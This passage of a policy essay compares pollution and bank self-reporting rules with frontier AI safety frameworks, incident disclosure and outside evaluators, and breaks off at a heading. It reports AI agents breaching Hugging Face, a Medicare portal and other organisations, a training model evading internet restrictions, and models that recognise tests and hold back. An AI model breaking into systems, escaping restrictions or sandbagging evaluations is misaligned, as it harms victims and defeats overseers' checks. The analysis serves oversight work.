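The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed, but there are some clues. Reported pollution in the reformed group jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy. There is also tentative evidence that audit firms reported more accurately at plants in the usual system after the colleges had recently rechecked one of the firms' clients. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher fees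 alone would have achieved much, because an unchecked auditor can keep the money or pass some of it to the client.

### What the polluters did

About six months after the last audit visits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and air pollution did not change significantly.

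The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the plants that cleaned up were mostly the dirtiest ones, which were still over the limit afterwards. The size of the average effect also depends on a few extremely dirty plants in the usual system. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although the researchers give good reasons to think those readings were real.

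The regulator's penalties help explain this pattern. When its inspectors found a reading up to one and a half times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its electricity in fewer than 10% of cases. For readings more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%. An honest audit was therefore dangerous mainly for the worst polluters, which may have made the reform easier for most plants to accept.

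The most encouraging result for a bank supervisor is that audit findings became more accurate even though a bad finding carried a serious penalty. Plants could no longer choose or pay their auditors, so the dirtiest plants had to reduce pollution to avoid trouble. But the experiment measured what auditors reported and what plants emitted, not what plant managers volunteered, so it doesn't show that firms became more candid. A bank also has more ways to hide a bad loan from an auditor than a factory has to hide its chimney emissions.

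Some plants also avoided scrutiny by not filing an audit. About 30% of plants in the reformed system filed none each year, compared with 26% in the usual system in the first year and 36% in the second. These differences could easily be due to chance, so they are not good evidence that the reform drove plants away or brought in those that had stayed out. Some of the missing plants had closed or claimed that the rule did not apply to them, but Duflo and colleagues found signs that especially dirty plants avoided filing under the usual system. To reach these plants, a regulator has to pursue firms that file nothing, as OSHA does with its sample of employers who failed to send in their injury summaries.

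Plants in both systems also knew when auditors would visit, and could have run their pollution controls harder on those days. Two years may be too short to show whether the engineering colleges would eventually collude with the auditors they were checking. The reform still looks cheap. Duflo and colleagues estimate that it cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, though they call the figures far from definitive.

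### Trivial confessions

Firms can respond to leniency by disclosing trivial violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico warned that companies might do this to distract regulators from serious ones, and later examined disclosures under the Audit Policy. They found that more than 90% concerned failures to report or keep records, and the violations firms disclosed were very different from those inspectors detected.

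Distraction is only one possible reason. Missing paperwork is easy to find in an audit, and a firm can correct it within 60 days more easily than it can rebuild a treatment plant. EPA's refusal to give credit for violations that have caused serious harm may also contribute. Missing paperwork can also be serious, since a company that never reported its emissions may have had something to hide.

One safeguard is to give credit only for problems that would otherwise have had serious consequences. Under the Federal Reserve's principle, for example, a bank gains nothing by reporting a fault that would never have led to an MRA. It is too early to tell whether this leads banks to report more serious problems. The principle makes the Federal Reserve most lenient about the deficiencies it considers most dangerous, whereas EPA withholds its discount from the most harmful violations. EPA's approach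 protects deterrence but gives a firm with a serious problem less reason to report it.

Regulators can also refuse to treat self-reporting as proof that a firm generally complies with the rules. This safeguard has better evidence behind it: Toffel and Short's 2008 draft found that disclosure did not significantly reduce scrutiny of firms with poor records. Regulators could therefore reward firms that reported violations without letting those with poor records avoid inspections by doing so.

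### Relabelled discoveries

Credit for self-identified problems also gives firms a reason to claim they found problems that the supervisor was about to find. Suppose the OCC asks Tarrow for its appraisal files two weeks before an examination. Tarrow's internal auditors promptly claim to have discovered that the office loans need a larger allowance, and the bank tells the OCC the next day. The problem would seem to count as self-identified under the wording of the OCC's manual, because no examiner had seen it yet. The Federal Reserve's memo is even looser because it does not define the term.

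EPA's rule is stricter, because a company cannot get credit once the agency is likely to find the violation anyway. A bank supervisor could similarly set a deadline, such as the day it requests the files. A strict deadline might discourage some late disclosures that would still save examiners time, so the supervisor could offer a smaller discount after that date instead of none.

Firms may also manipulate the date of discovery. If the 21 days started only when a company's lawyers confirmed a violation, the company could put off asking them. EPA therefore counts the 21 days from when any employee has reasonable grounds to believe that a violation may have occurred. At Tarrow, that would be when the loan officers first expected to lose $20 million, not when the chief executive heard about it.

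There is little evidence on how well these rules work. Short and Toffel found that confessions follow inspections, which suggests that EPA's conditions do not exclude everything that firms disclose under pressure. But an inspection can also prompt a firm to look for other violations that the inspectors would have missed. The small rise in restatements just before bank examinations could have either explanation too. Examiners could at least check the dates on a bank's internal documents, and the Gujarat experiment suggests that unannounced checks on a random sample would make false dates riskier.

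### Credit as permission

A firm that can always report its problems with little penalty may take less care to avoid them. Tarrow might let its appraisals lapse every year, report the problem each autumn as self-identified, and start ordering new ones. EPA limits this by excluding repeated violations and by recovering what the company saved. The OCC marks an MRA as "repeat" if the same problem led to an earlier MRA or enforcement action and returns within three years of the OCC closing it. If credit for self-identification reduced the first MRA to an observation, a later MRA for the same problem would not be marked as a repeat.

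The Federal Reserve could have the same difficulty. Guynn and Williams tell staff to close an MRA as soon as the bank has fixed the problem, without waiting to see whether the repair lasts, and to issue a new MRA or take stronger action if the repair fails. But a bank that finds the failed repair itself can apparently claim the presumption again. Supervisors could prevent this by recording self-identified problems and refusing credit for the same one twice.

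Firms that disclosed violations under the Audit Policy improved on average. This is somewhat reassuring, because their performance should have got worse if most of them had treated leniency as permission. Facilities with poor records did not improve significantly, which is less reassuring because those firms are the most likely to abuse the arrangement. *Virtue or Else*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, reports Short's finding that promises to self-police lead to better compliance only under certain conditions, and that watching firms works better than warning them.

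US bank supervisors risk discouraging reporting by examining banks less often, even as they offer more credit for self-reporting. With *s* at 2, Tarrow reports its shortfall if the chance of discovery is 0.3. If less frequent examinations lowered that chance to 0.2, hiding the shortfall would cost $2.4 million and reporting it would cost $3 million, so the bank would hide it despite the credit.

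## What AI safety findings trigger, and what developers have disclosed

Bank examiners grade banks on a scale the banks did not write, but the companies that build the most capable AI models mostly grade themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, have each published a policy that lists dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, and describes the safeguards a model needs once it has them. The developer sets the threshold, chooses and runs most of the tests, and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. If crossing it brings delay and expense, the developer has much the same reason as Tarrow to avoid that finding, and far more control over whether it is made.

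### OpenAI's two thresholds

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines High and Critical levels of capability. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must not release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model at the Critical level could open new routes to severe harm. It also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it, so a Critical finding can interrupt internal work.

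OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, but the company's leadership makes the final decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) adds that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee these decisions. Everyone involved works for OpenAI or helps govern it, and outsiders mostly learn what the company chooses to publish.

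The wording also leaves a lot to judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from 2025, called the High threshold for cyberattacks vague and pointed out that it requires a model to automate attacks, although a model might help human attackers enormously before it could do that. The critique also found it very unclear how much assurance OpenAI would need that its misuse safeguards worked. OpenAI has since decided to replace the document, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the rewrite was under way.

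Who does the assessing is also disputed. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, and OpenAI replied that the team remained.

### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Until 2026, a finding under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* led directly to a requirement. Under the May 2025 version, the company could release a model that had crossed a threshold only after putting in place stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3. Anthropic activated them the same month. It had barely defined the levels above ASL-3, but they would have been much harder to meet.

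Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, loosened the link. It separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer promises to meet the second standard alone. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- The thresholds proved ambiguous. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic cannot argue that the risk is low, but those tests do not show that the risk is high either. Laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.
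- Governments had moved slowly on AI safety and were giving priority to competitiveness and growth.
- One company might be unable to meet the highest requirements. A RAND report describes its top standard for protecting a model from theft as "currently not possible".

The staff member who led the rewrite, speaking for himself and not for Anthropic, said a large part of his motive was pressure on the threshold judgements, which the announcement doesn't mention. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have obliged the company to pause or slow down on its own, which could have damaged it badly and, in his view, done the public little good. He felt strong pressure to conclude that models lacked the capabilities and that safeguards were on track. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions, but he expected honest risk assessment to become easier once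 an unfavourable conclusion had lighter consequences.

This is unusually direct evidence that a trigger with burdensome consequences can affect a judgement. But it is the account of one person who favoured the change, and he describes pressure rather than a false finding.

Version 3.0 lowers *s*, the term in the reporting inequality for the burden of the scrutiny that follows a report. But *s* was high mostly because of the pause, which also provided the protection, so critics count the change against Anthropic. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin. One is that the company abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risks were under control.

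### What an Anthropic finding triggers now

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. Its own specialists draft the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development goes ahead. After approving the report, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body. The board and the trust must approve it only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose similar risks anyway. Anthropic shows the full text to at least 200 employees and publishes a redacted version.

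The most consequential threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic considers this threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects progress at double the earlier rate and automation is a plausible cause. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. For example, if computing power and better algorithms together used to make training nine times more effective each year, the doubled rate would make it 81 times (9 × 9) more effective.

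A model that crosses this threshold counts as "highly capable", which has two main consequences. Anthropic must get an outside review if it has removed so much from the public risk report that readers can't judge its conclusions. It must also delay development and release as needed, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The delay can end when Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

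The policy also sets a deadline for models that Anthropic uses internally. If Anthropic determines that one of them poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any model it has publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The 30 days start when Anthropic makes that determination, so it could take two months to decide and still meet the deadline. Under the EPA's Audit Policy, the disclosure period starts when an employee first has grounds for suspicion.

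### How testing choices affect a finding

A developer can affect the result by choosing how hard to test. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of its policy, which includes an October 2024 review of where it had fallen short. Some evaluations had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts.

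These techniques can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. Suppose a model solves a dangerous task on 20% of attempts, and the developer sets the threshold at a 50% success rate. The model is well below the threshold with one attempt, but with ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A developer that allows only one attempt can therefore accurately report that the model is below the threshold, even though an attacker willing to keep trying would find it useful.

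In the same review, Anthropic admitted that it had completed one round of tests three days late and had replaced a test specified in the policy. It judged that all the lapses posed minimal risk. It also extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. Anthropic was candid in publishing the lapses, but most were procedural, like most of the violations that companies disclosed to the EPA. The weak testing was more serious because it could have hidden a dangerous capability.

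Even thorough tests may not settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier threshold for automated research, but acknowledged that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. That promise reduced the pressure on Anthropic's judgement, because the company would do much of the work that crossing the threshold required either way.

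A developer can also redefine the threshold. The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes made since the previous edition to the thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic described the first change as a clarification and said the second was meant to track the threat better. The first does not look like an attempt to escape a finding, since Anthropic declared that threshold met a few months later. But the power to redefine a threshold matters however a company has used it so far, and Tarrow has no such power over the definition of a 3.

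### The threshold Anthropic declared in November

Anthropic made that declaration in a prospectus, the document a company gives investors before it sells shares to the public. Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that in the version filed on 2 November, the company warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, a warning missing from the 26 October version. Anthropic also admitted in the filing that it had in the past noticed such an acceleration only after it had happened.

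Three days later METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published an assessment based on internal data and interviews with staff. It concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This finding resembles the threshold in Anthropic's policy but uses a different baseline. METR compared the pace with a year earlier, when AI may already have been speeding up the work, while the policy compares it with progress made without much help from AI. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that heavy redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

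On 9 November, Anthropic reported that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. The next day the company told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the two statements are compatible because Anthropic based the second on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. What the finding requires is less clear, because the policy demands an outside review only when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model, and Anthropic had just concluded that its newest released model was not one.

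The timing and audience were both deliberate. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, so a company has a reason to mention a threshold it is about to cross. Investors may also welcome the news. When Tarrow admits that it will lose $20 million, every reader thinks less of the bank, but a developer that announces a dangerous capability is also announcing a powerful product. So the market cost of disclosure, *m*, could be negative, and the developer might be tempted to exaggerate. Early disclosure of a capability is therefore weaker evidence of candour than early disclosure of an accident.

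Anthropic then slowed down, announcing on 30 November that it would pause the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the delay as a precaution that no incident had prompted. He called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. It is unclear how much the threshold finding contributed to either decision.

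### What the laws add

Company policies are voluntary. Most of the laws so far require developers to publish such policies and report serious incidents, but let developers set the thresholds. Anthropic cites California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU AI Act as rules that require developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

SB 53, as signed in September 2025, also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, which is probably far less than a six-week delay to a major model would cost.

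The law defines such incidents narrowly. Losing control of a model counts if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts if this materially increases catastrophic risk. If an AI agent broke into another company's servers without injuring anyone, the incident might not qualify, and the developer would be the first to decide whether it did.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Under the EU AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Commission can also demand documents and evaluate a model itself, so it can make its own findings, much as a bank examiner can. It can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

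Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires annual audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). In California, AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to register with the state. SB 813, introduced there the same year, would let private bodies approved by the attorney general certify developers, who would then gain some protection in lawsuits. To get that protection, developers might look for a lenient certifier, as the factories in Gujarat seem to have looked for lenient auditors.

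Other government evaluations depend on the developer's cooperation. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, tests models by agreement and cannot block a release. Amodei has proposed that government agencies or licensed third parties conduct mandatory tests, and that regulators be able to block training and internal use as well as release. Like tougher bank examiners, such tests would make problems more likely to be discovered and the consequences of discovery more serious, so developers might voluntarily disclose either more or less.

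### Early and late disclosures

OpenAI quickly disclosed one finding that was burdensome for the company. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI had come to that conclusion the night before. In September, its *Path to Astra* confirmed the finding and named Astra its first model at that level, which meant stronger safeguards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring OpenAI announced in August adds about 20% in computing overhead.

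OpenAI was already under close scrutiny by then. In July its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both that attack and the preliminary finding on Astra as reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards. OpenAI had less to lose by admitting another problem, like the firms that confessed to the EPA after an inspection.

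Hugging Face first disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to its technical report, OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. A victim with its own records exposed what the developer had missed, much as hospital bills revealed falls missing from nursing homes' reports.

OpenAI was slower to report the Australian case. It learned in August that one of its agents had gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and told the government on 10 September (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). On 16 September it disclosed six more incidents and introduced a new process for reporting safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026).

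Four days later, a model in training got around restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI had reported this by 25 September, according to Press Trust of India. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, by the Chinese news site IT之家, reports that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests, in incidents going back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency. Calvin's list includes a letter to Congress in which Anthropic blamed these incidents on a misconfiguration rather than on the models' goals, an explanation it later walked back. Evidently, a developer can disclose an incident promptly and still give an unreliable explanation of its cause.

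| Case | Earliest date | Disclosure by the developer | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra might be Critical | OpenAI concludes this on 6 August | 7 August, to the public | 1 day |
| Access to the Medicare portal | OpenAI learns of it in August | 10 September, to the Australian government | 10 to 40 days |
| Model in training gets around internet restrictions | Incident on 20 September | By 25 September, in a published report | Up to 5 days |
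| Breaches of three organisations | First incident in April | 30 July, to the public | 3 to 4 months |

The intervals are not strictly comparable. The last one starts at the first breach, which Anthropic may have learned of much later. A developer also needs time to work out what an agent did, whereas it already has its own test results. The fastest disclosure concerned a capability, which fits the idea that such findings have some commercial appeal, but four cases are too few to establish a pattern.

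### What followed the disclosures

OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare portal, and by October an Australian inquiry was questioning the company. California sued OpenAI in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI had publicly acknowledged the attack months before the suit.

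Other developers could conclude from this either that admitting incidents gets a company taken to court, or that officials are harder on companies that admit incidents late or have them exposed by someone else. The order of events cannot show which is right, because the attack was public knowledge and California might have sued even if OpenAI had said nothing. Telling the two apart would require similar incidents that developers disclosed at different speeds, and there are too few.

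Bonta's figure of 80 is higher than the number OpenAI had announced, but that also doesn't mean OpenAI concealed the rest. A state suing a company has reason to count broadly. Some of the 80 may be events that OpenAI had already published, or minor ones that it didn't regard as incidents. Readers can infer little about OpenAI's candour from the gap until both sides use the same definition of an incident.

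### Why the visible cases are a poor sample

These cases became public because a victim noticed something, a company was preparing to sell shares, or a developer chose to speak. An incident that stays inside a developer's own systems has no outside victim, so it may never become public if the developer doesn't want to publicise it. The known cases are therefore not a random sample of incidents, and studying them more closely would not reveal how many others there were.

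Even if every developer is honest, the number of incidents each one discloses depends partly on how much of its records it has searched. Suppose two developers each find six incidents and disclose them all. The first searched all its records, but the second searched only a random tenth, so it probably has about 60 incidents in total. If the second developer searched the rest next year and published the results, it would look about ten times as dangerous as the first, although only its knowledge of its own incidents had changed.

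An outsider could tell these two developers apart only by knowing how much each had searched or by independently checking some of the records. Outside evaluators have begun to get that kind of access, though researchers quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) consider OpenAI's version very narrow.

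## How AI safety audits could keep disclosure accurate

Merrow Labs, an invented developer, plans to release a new model in two weeks. Its safety team tests whether the model can break into simulated corporate networks without human help. Merrow's policy sets the danger threshold at success in half of all attempts, and the model succeeds in 11 out of 20. This result is a warning but not proof that the model has reached the threshold, because a model with a true success rate of 40% would score 11 or more in about 13% of such tests. A larger test would settle the question before the launch.

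Merrow can run the larger test and report the result, run it and hide the result, or launch without running it. Suppose the model is over the threshold. New safeguards cost $10 million, and each week of delay costs $5 million. Merrow's regulator has powers that Amodei has proposed for real regulators, including the power to stop a launch. If the regulator discovers the problem itself, it takes the model off the market for 12 weeks, which costs Merrow $60 million, and also fines Merrow $40 million if the company knew. The chance of discovery is 0.2, or 0.7 if outside evaluators already work inside the company. Table figures are in millions of dollars.

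| Arrangement | Report | Know and hide | Not look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any finding stops the launch for 12 weeks | 70 | 22 | 14 |
| Prompt self-reporting cuts the delay to two weeks | 20 | 22 | 14 |
| Any finding stops the launch, and evaluators are present | 70 | 77 | 49 |
| Self-reporting cuts the delay, and evaluators are present | 20 | 77 | 49 |

The rule in the first row gives Merrow good reason to skip the larger test, even though it looks strict. With credit for reporting alone, Merrow would report a result it had but would still prefer not to have one. The same is true when evaluators are present and any finding stops the launch. Testing and reporting is Merrow's best choice only when the credit is combined with evaluators. With the credit in place, even a 29% chance of discovery by the evaluators is enough.

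These figures leave out harm the model might do to other people and damage a disaster would do to Merrow. A developer that took either seriously might report under all four arrangements.

### Lighter consequences for a developer that reports

The EPA's Audit Policy provides some support for giving firms credit for problems they identify themselves, since the firms that disclosed violations under it improved on average. Merrow might have to tell the regulator about a problem within 48 hours to earn the shorter delay. It could abuse this rule by arguing about when it found the problem, because a result of 11 out of 20 only suggests that there is one. To prevent this, the regulator could count the 48 hours from the first score above the threshold and accept "we cannot rule it out" as a full report. OpenAI's first announcement about Astra took that form. Merrow would then get credit without declaring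 its model dangerous, and would lose the credit if it waited until it was sure.

Graded consequences would reduce the pressure to underreport successes at the threshold. If ten successes bring a 12-week stop and nine bring none, the tenth success costs Merrow $60 million. Suppose instead that five successes bring a one-week delay and each further success adds a week. Merrow would then face a seven-week delay for its 11 successes, and removing one from the record would save only $5 million. Begley and colleagues found that banks underreported trading risk more where the benefit of doing so jumped, which supports this design. But German banks understated loan risk even without a jump, so a graded scale would still leave some temptation, though a smaller one, at every score. Its lower steps may also achieve little, as Gujarat's rare penalties for small breaches suggest.

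Merrow's findings could also help other developers. If its model got into most networks by the same unexpected route, rivals should test for that too. Merrow could report the route through a confidential learning channel, run by a body with no say over launches or fines. That body would remove the company's name and pass on the lesson, as NASA does for pilots. Anonymity is harder to protect in AI than in aviation, where many pilots file similar reports. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so a description of the test might be enough to identify Merrow. NASA's system also gives no protection for accidents and crimes. An AI channel would need a similar exclusion for threshold results, or Merrow could file its result there and launch on schedule.

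One recent proposal for dealing with incidents is closer to an accident investigation. METR's *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, published in July 2026, covers cases where AI agents take sophisticated actions that people did not intend. It outlines the questions outside investigators should answer and the access they might need.

The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack shows how hard this is. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), two METR staff members and a researcher from another non-profit had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which the investigators themselves said have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Investigators working this way can establish the scale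 of an incident but still miss something important because the agents overlooked it.

Outsiders also find flaws in models after release. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose "safe harbors" to protect auditors and researchers who look for safety problems in good faith. The protection would depend on good auditing practice, so it would not excuse carelessness. A university researcher who found the same weakness in Merrow's model could then report it without fearing a lawsuit. Safe harbors would make outsiders more likely to find flaws after a launch, but would do little in the two weeks before it, when few outsiders can use the model.

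### Tests that a developer cannot skip or edit

A regulator could require the larger test whenever the first score is above a threshold such as eight out of 20. A missing test is easy to notice, so suppose Merrow is certain to pay the $40 million fine if it skips one. With no evaluators present, skipping the test would then cost $54 million instead of $14 million. But if any finding still stops the launch, hiding the result costs only $22 million, so the requirement would lead Merrow to run the test and hide what it finds instead of skipping it. The requirement works better alongside credit for reporting, which makes reporting slightly cheaper than hiding.

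The requirement also needs someone to enforce it. In 2018, fewer than half of the workplaces required to send OSHA an injury summary did so. A developer can also comply and still test badly, for instance by giving the model one attempt where an attacker would make ten. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to be free to define their own measures, not only check the ones the company chose.

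Access to raw results lets evaluators detect selective reporting. Suppose the model's true success rate is 55%, so that it scores below the threshold of ten out of 20 in about a quarter of tests. If Merrow repeats the test three times, it has a 58% chance of at least one score below the threshold, and it can report that score without stating anything false. An evaluator who sees only the summary will read "nine out of 20" and won't learn about the first test or the other two repeats, which are all in the logs.

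The developers that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* have already granted such access. They shared their most capable internal models and the models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). Reading that reasoning could help an evaluator notice that a model had recognised a test and held back.

Logs are still the developer's own records, like a bank's loan files. Staff who expect outsiders to read them may run awkward tests where they won't be logged, or discuss the results only in person. Falls that nursing homes had not reported showed up in hospital bills, which the homes did not write. The nearest equivalent in AI is for evaluators to test the model themselves.

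Evaluators should do some of their checks without warning. In Gujarat, engineers repeated a random fifth of the auditors' pollution readings, and evaluators could repeat a random fifth of Merrow's tests on the exact version it planned to release. If Merrow knew the date, it could prepare a better-behaved version, much as German banks bought safer bonds before the ECB's review. METR designed its assessment to be repeated periodically, whatever the companies are releasing, so a developer gains less by preparing one model for inspection. But the companies had to agree to take part, so the assessment could hardly surprise them. Unannounced checks will probably be practical only where evaluators already have accounts and computing power inside the company.

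### What Anthropic and OpenAI have set up

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Altman made the same promise for OpenAI that day. Both companies have since given evaluators access, but on very different terms.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-level access. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company computers, office space and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access, with METR alone at the top. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit,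 is in the lowest tier and needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from Transluce, details Transluce's terms. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms of Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The table compares both sets of terms with METR's at Anthropic.

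| Terms | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing, under the September pledge | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Close to that of internal risk teams, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
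| Conversations with staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague | OpenAI selects the staff | OpenAI approves the researchers in advance |
| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

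OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. That may happen, since Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027. METR also has a fair amount of freedom within its assignment at OpenAI, where it would set its own priorities in studying the company's largest reinforcement learning run.

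At Merrow, an evaluator working on Anthropic's terms might hear about the 11 successes from a colleague within a day or two, while one assigned to look for deceptive behaviour on OpenAI's terms might never see a hacking test. Merrow's model would be internal until launch, so Transluce could not publish results on it before then. It could only put them in the unredacted report, which at OpenAI goes to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

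Apollo's terms bar it from publishing what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes the fact independently. This protects OpenAI from mistaken remarks, but it also lets the company keep an accurate one out of the report. Apollo may, however, disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions. If Merrow refused to confirm a remark about a hacking test, readers would probably suspect the worst, so the company would have some reason to confirm it.

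### What an evaluator's presence can change

METR has already publicly disagreed with a developer about a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk. But it found that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold, which Anthropic did not declare met until November.

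This is good evidence that outsiders with access can reach a less convenient conclusion than the developer does. But METR published its review on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date of the models it covered, and Merrow launches in two weeks. To affect a launch, an evaluator needs to see results as they come in.

Readers also had to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat quotes McCandlish as saying that work on the assessment began well before the embedded programme and is separate from it. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment, whereas the terms for embedded evaluators limit redactions to narrow categories.

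If evaluators are always present, a regulator could also review every powerful model equally closely, so that a finding adds little scrutiny. Friesen's model gives some theoretical support for separating scrutiny from findings. Anthropic did something similar when it promised sabotage reports for all its stronger models, whether or not they crossed a threshold.

Suppose every launch at Merrow includes a six-week outside review, and a bad result adds two weeks whoever finds it. Excluding the six weeks, which Merrow spends in any case, reporting a bad result costs $20 million, hiding it costs 0.7 × (10 + 10 + 40) = $42 million, and not running the test costs $14 million. When a bad result has the same consequences whoever finds it, not testing is always cheaper than testing and reporting, unless someone else is certain to find it. Constant scrutiny therefore works only if the evaluators run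 the test or the regulator requires it. It also delays harmless models, and evaluators who share an office with a developer's staff for years may grow reluctant to embarrass them.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

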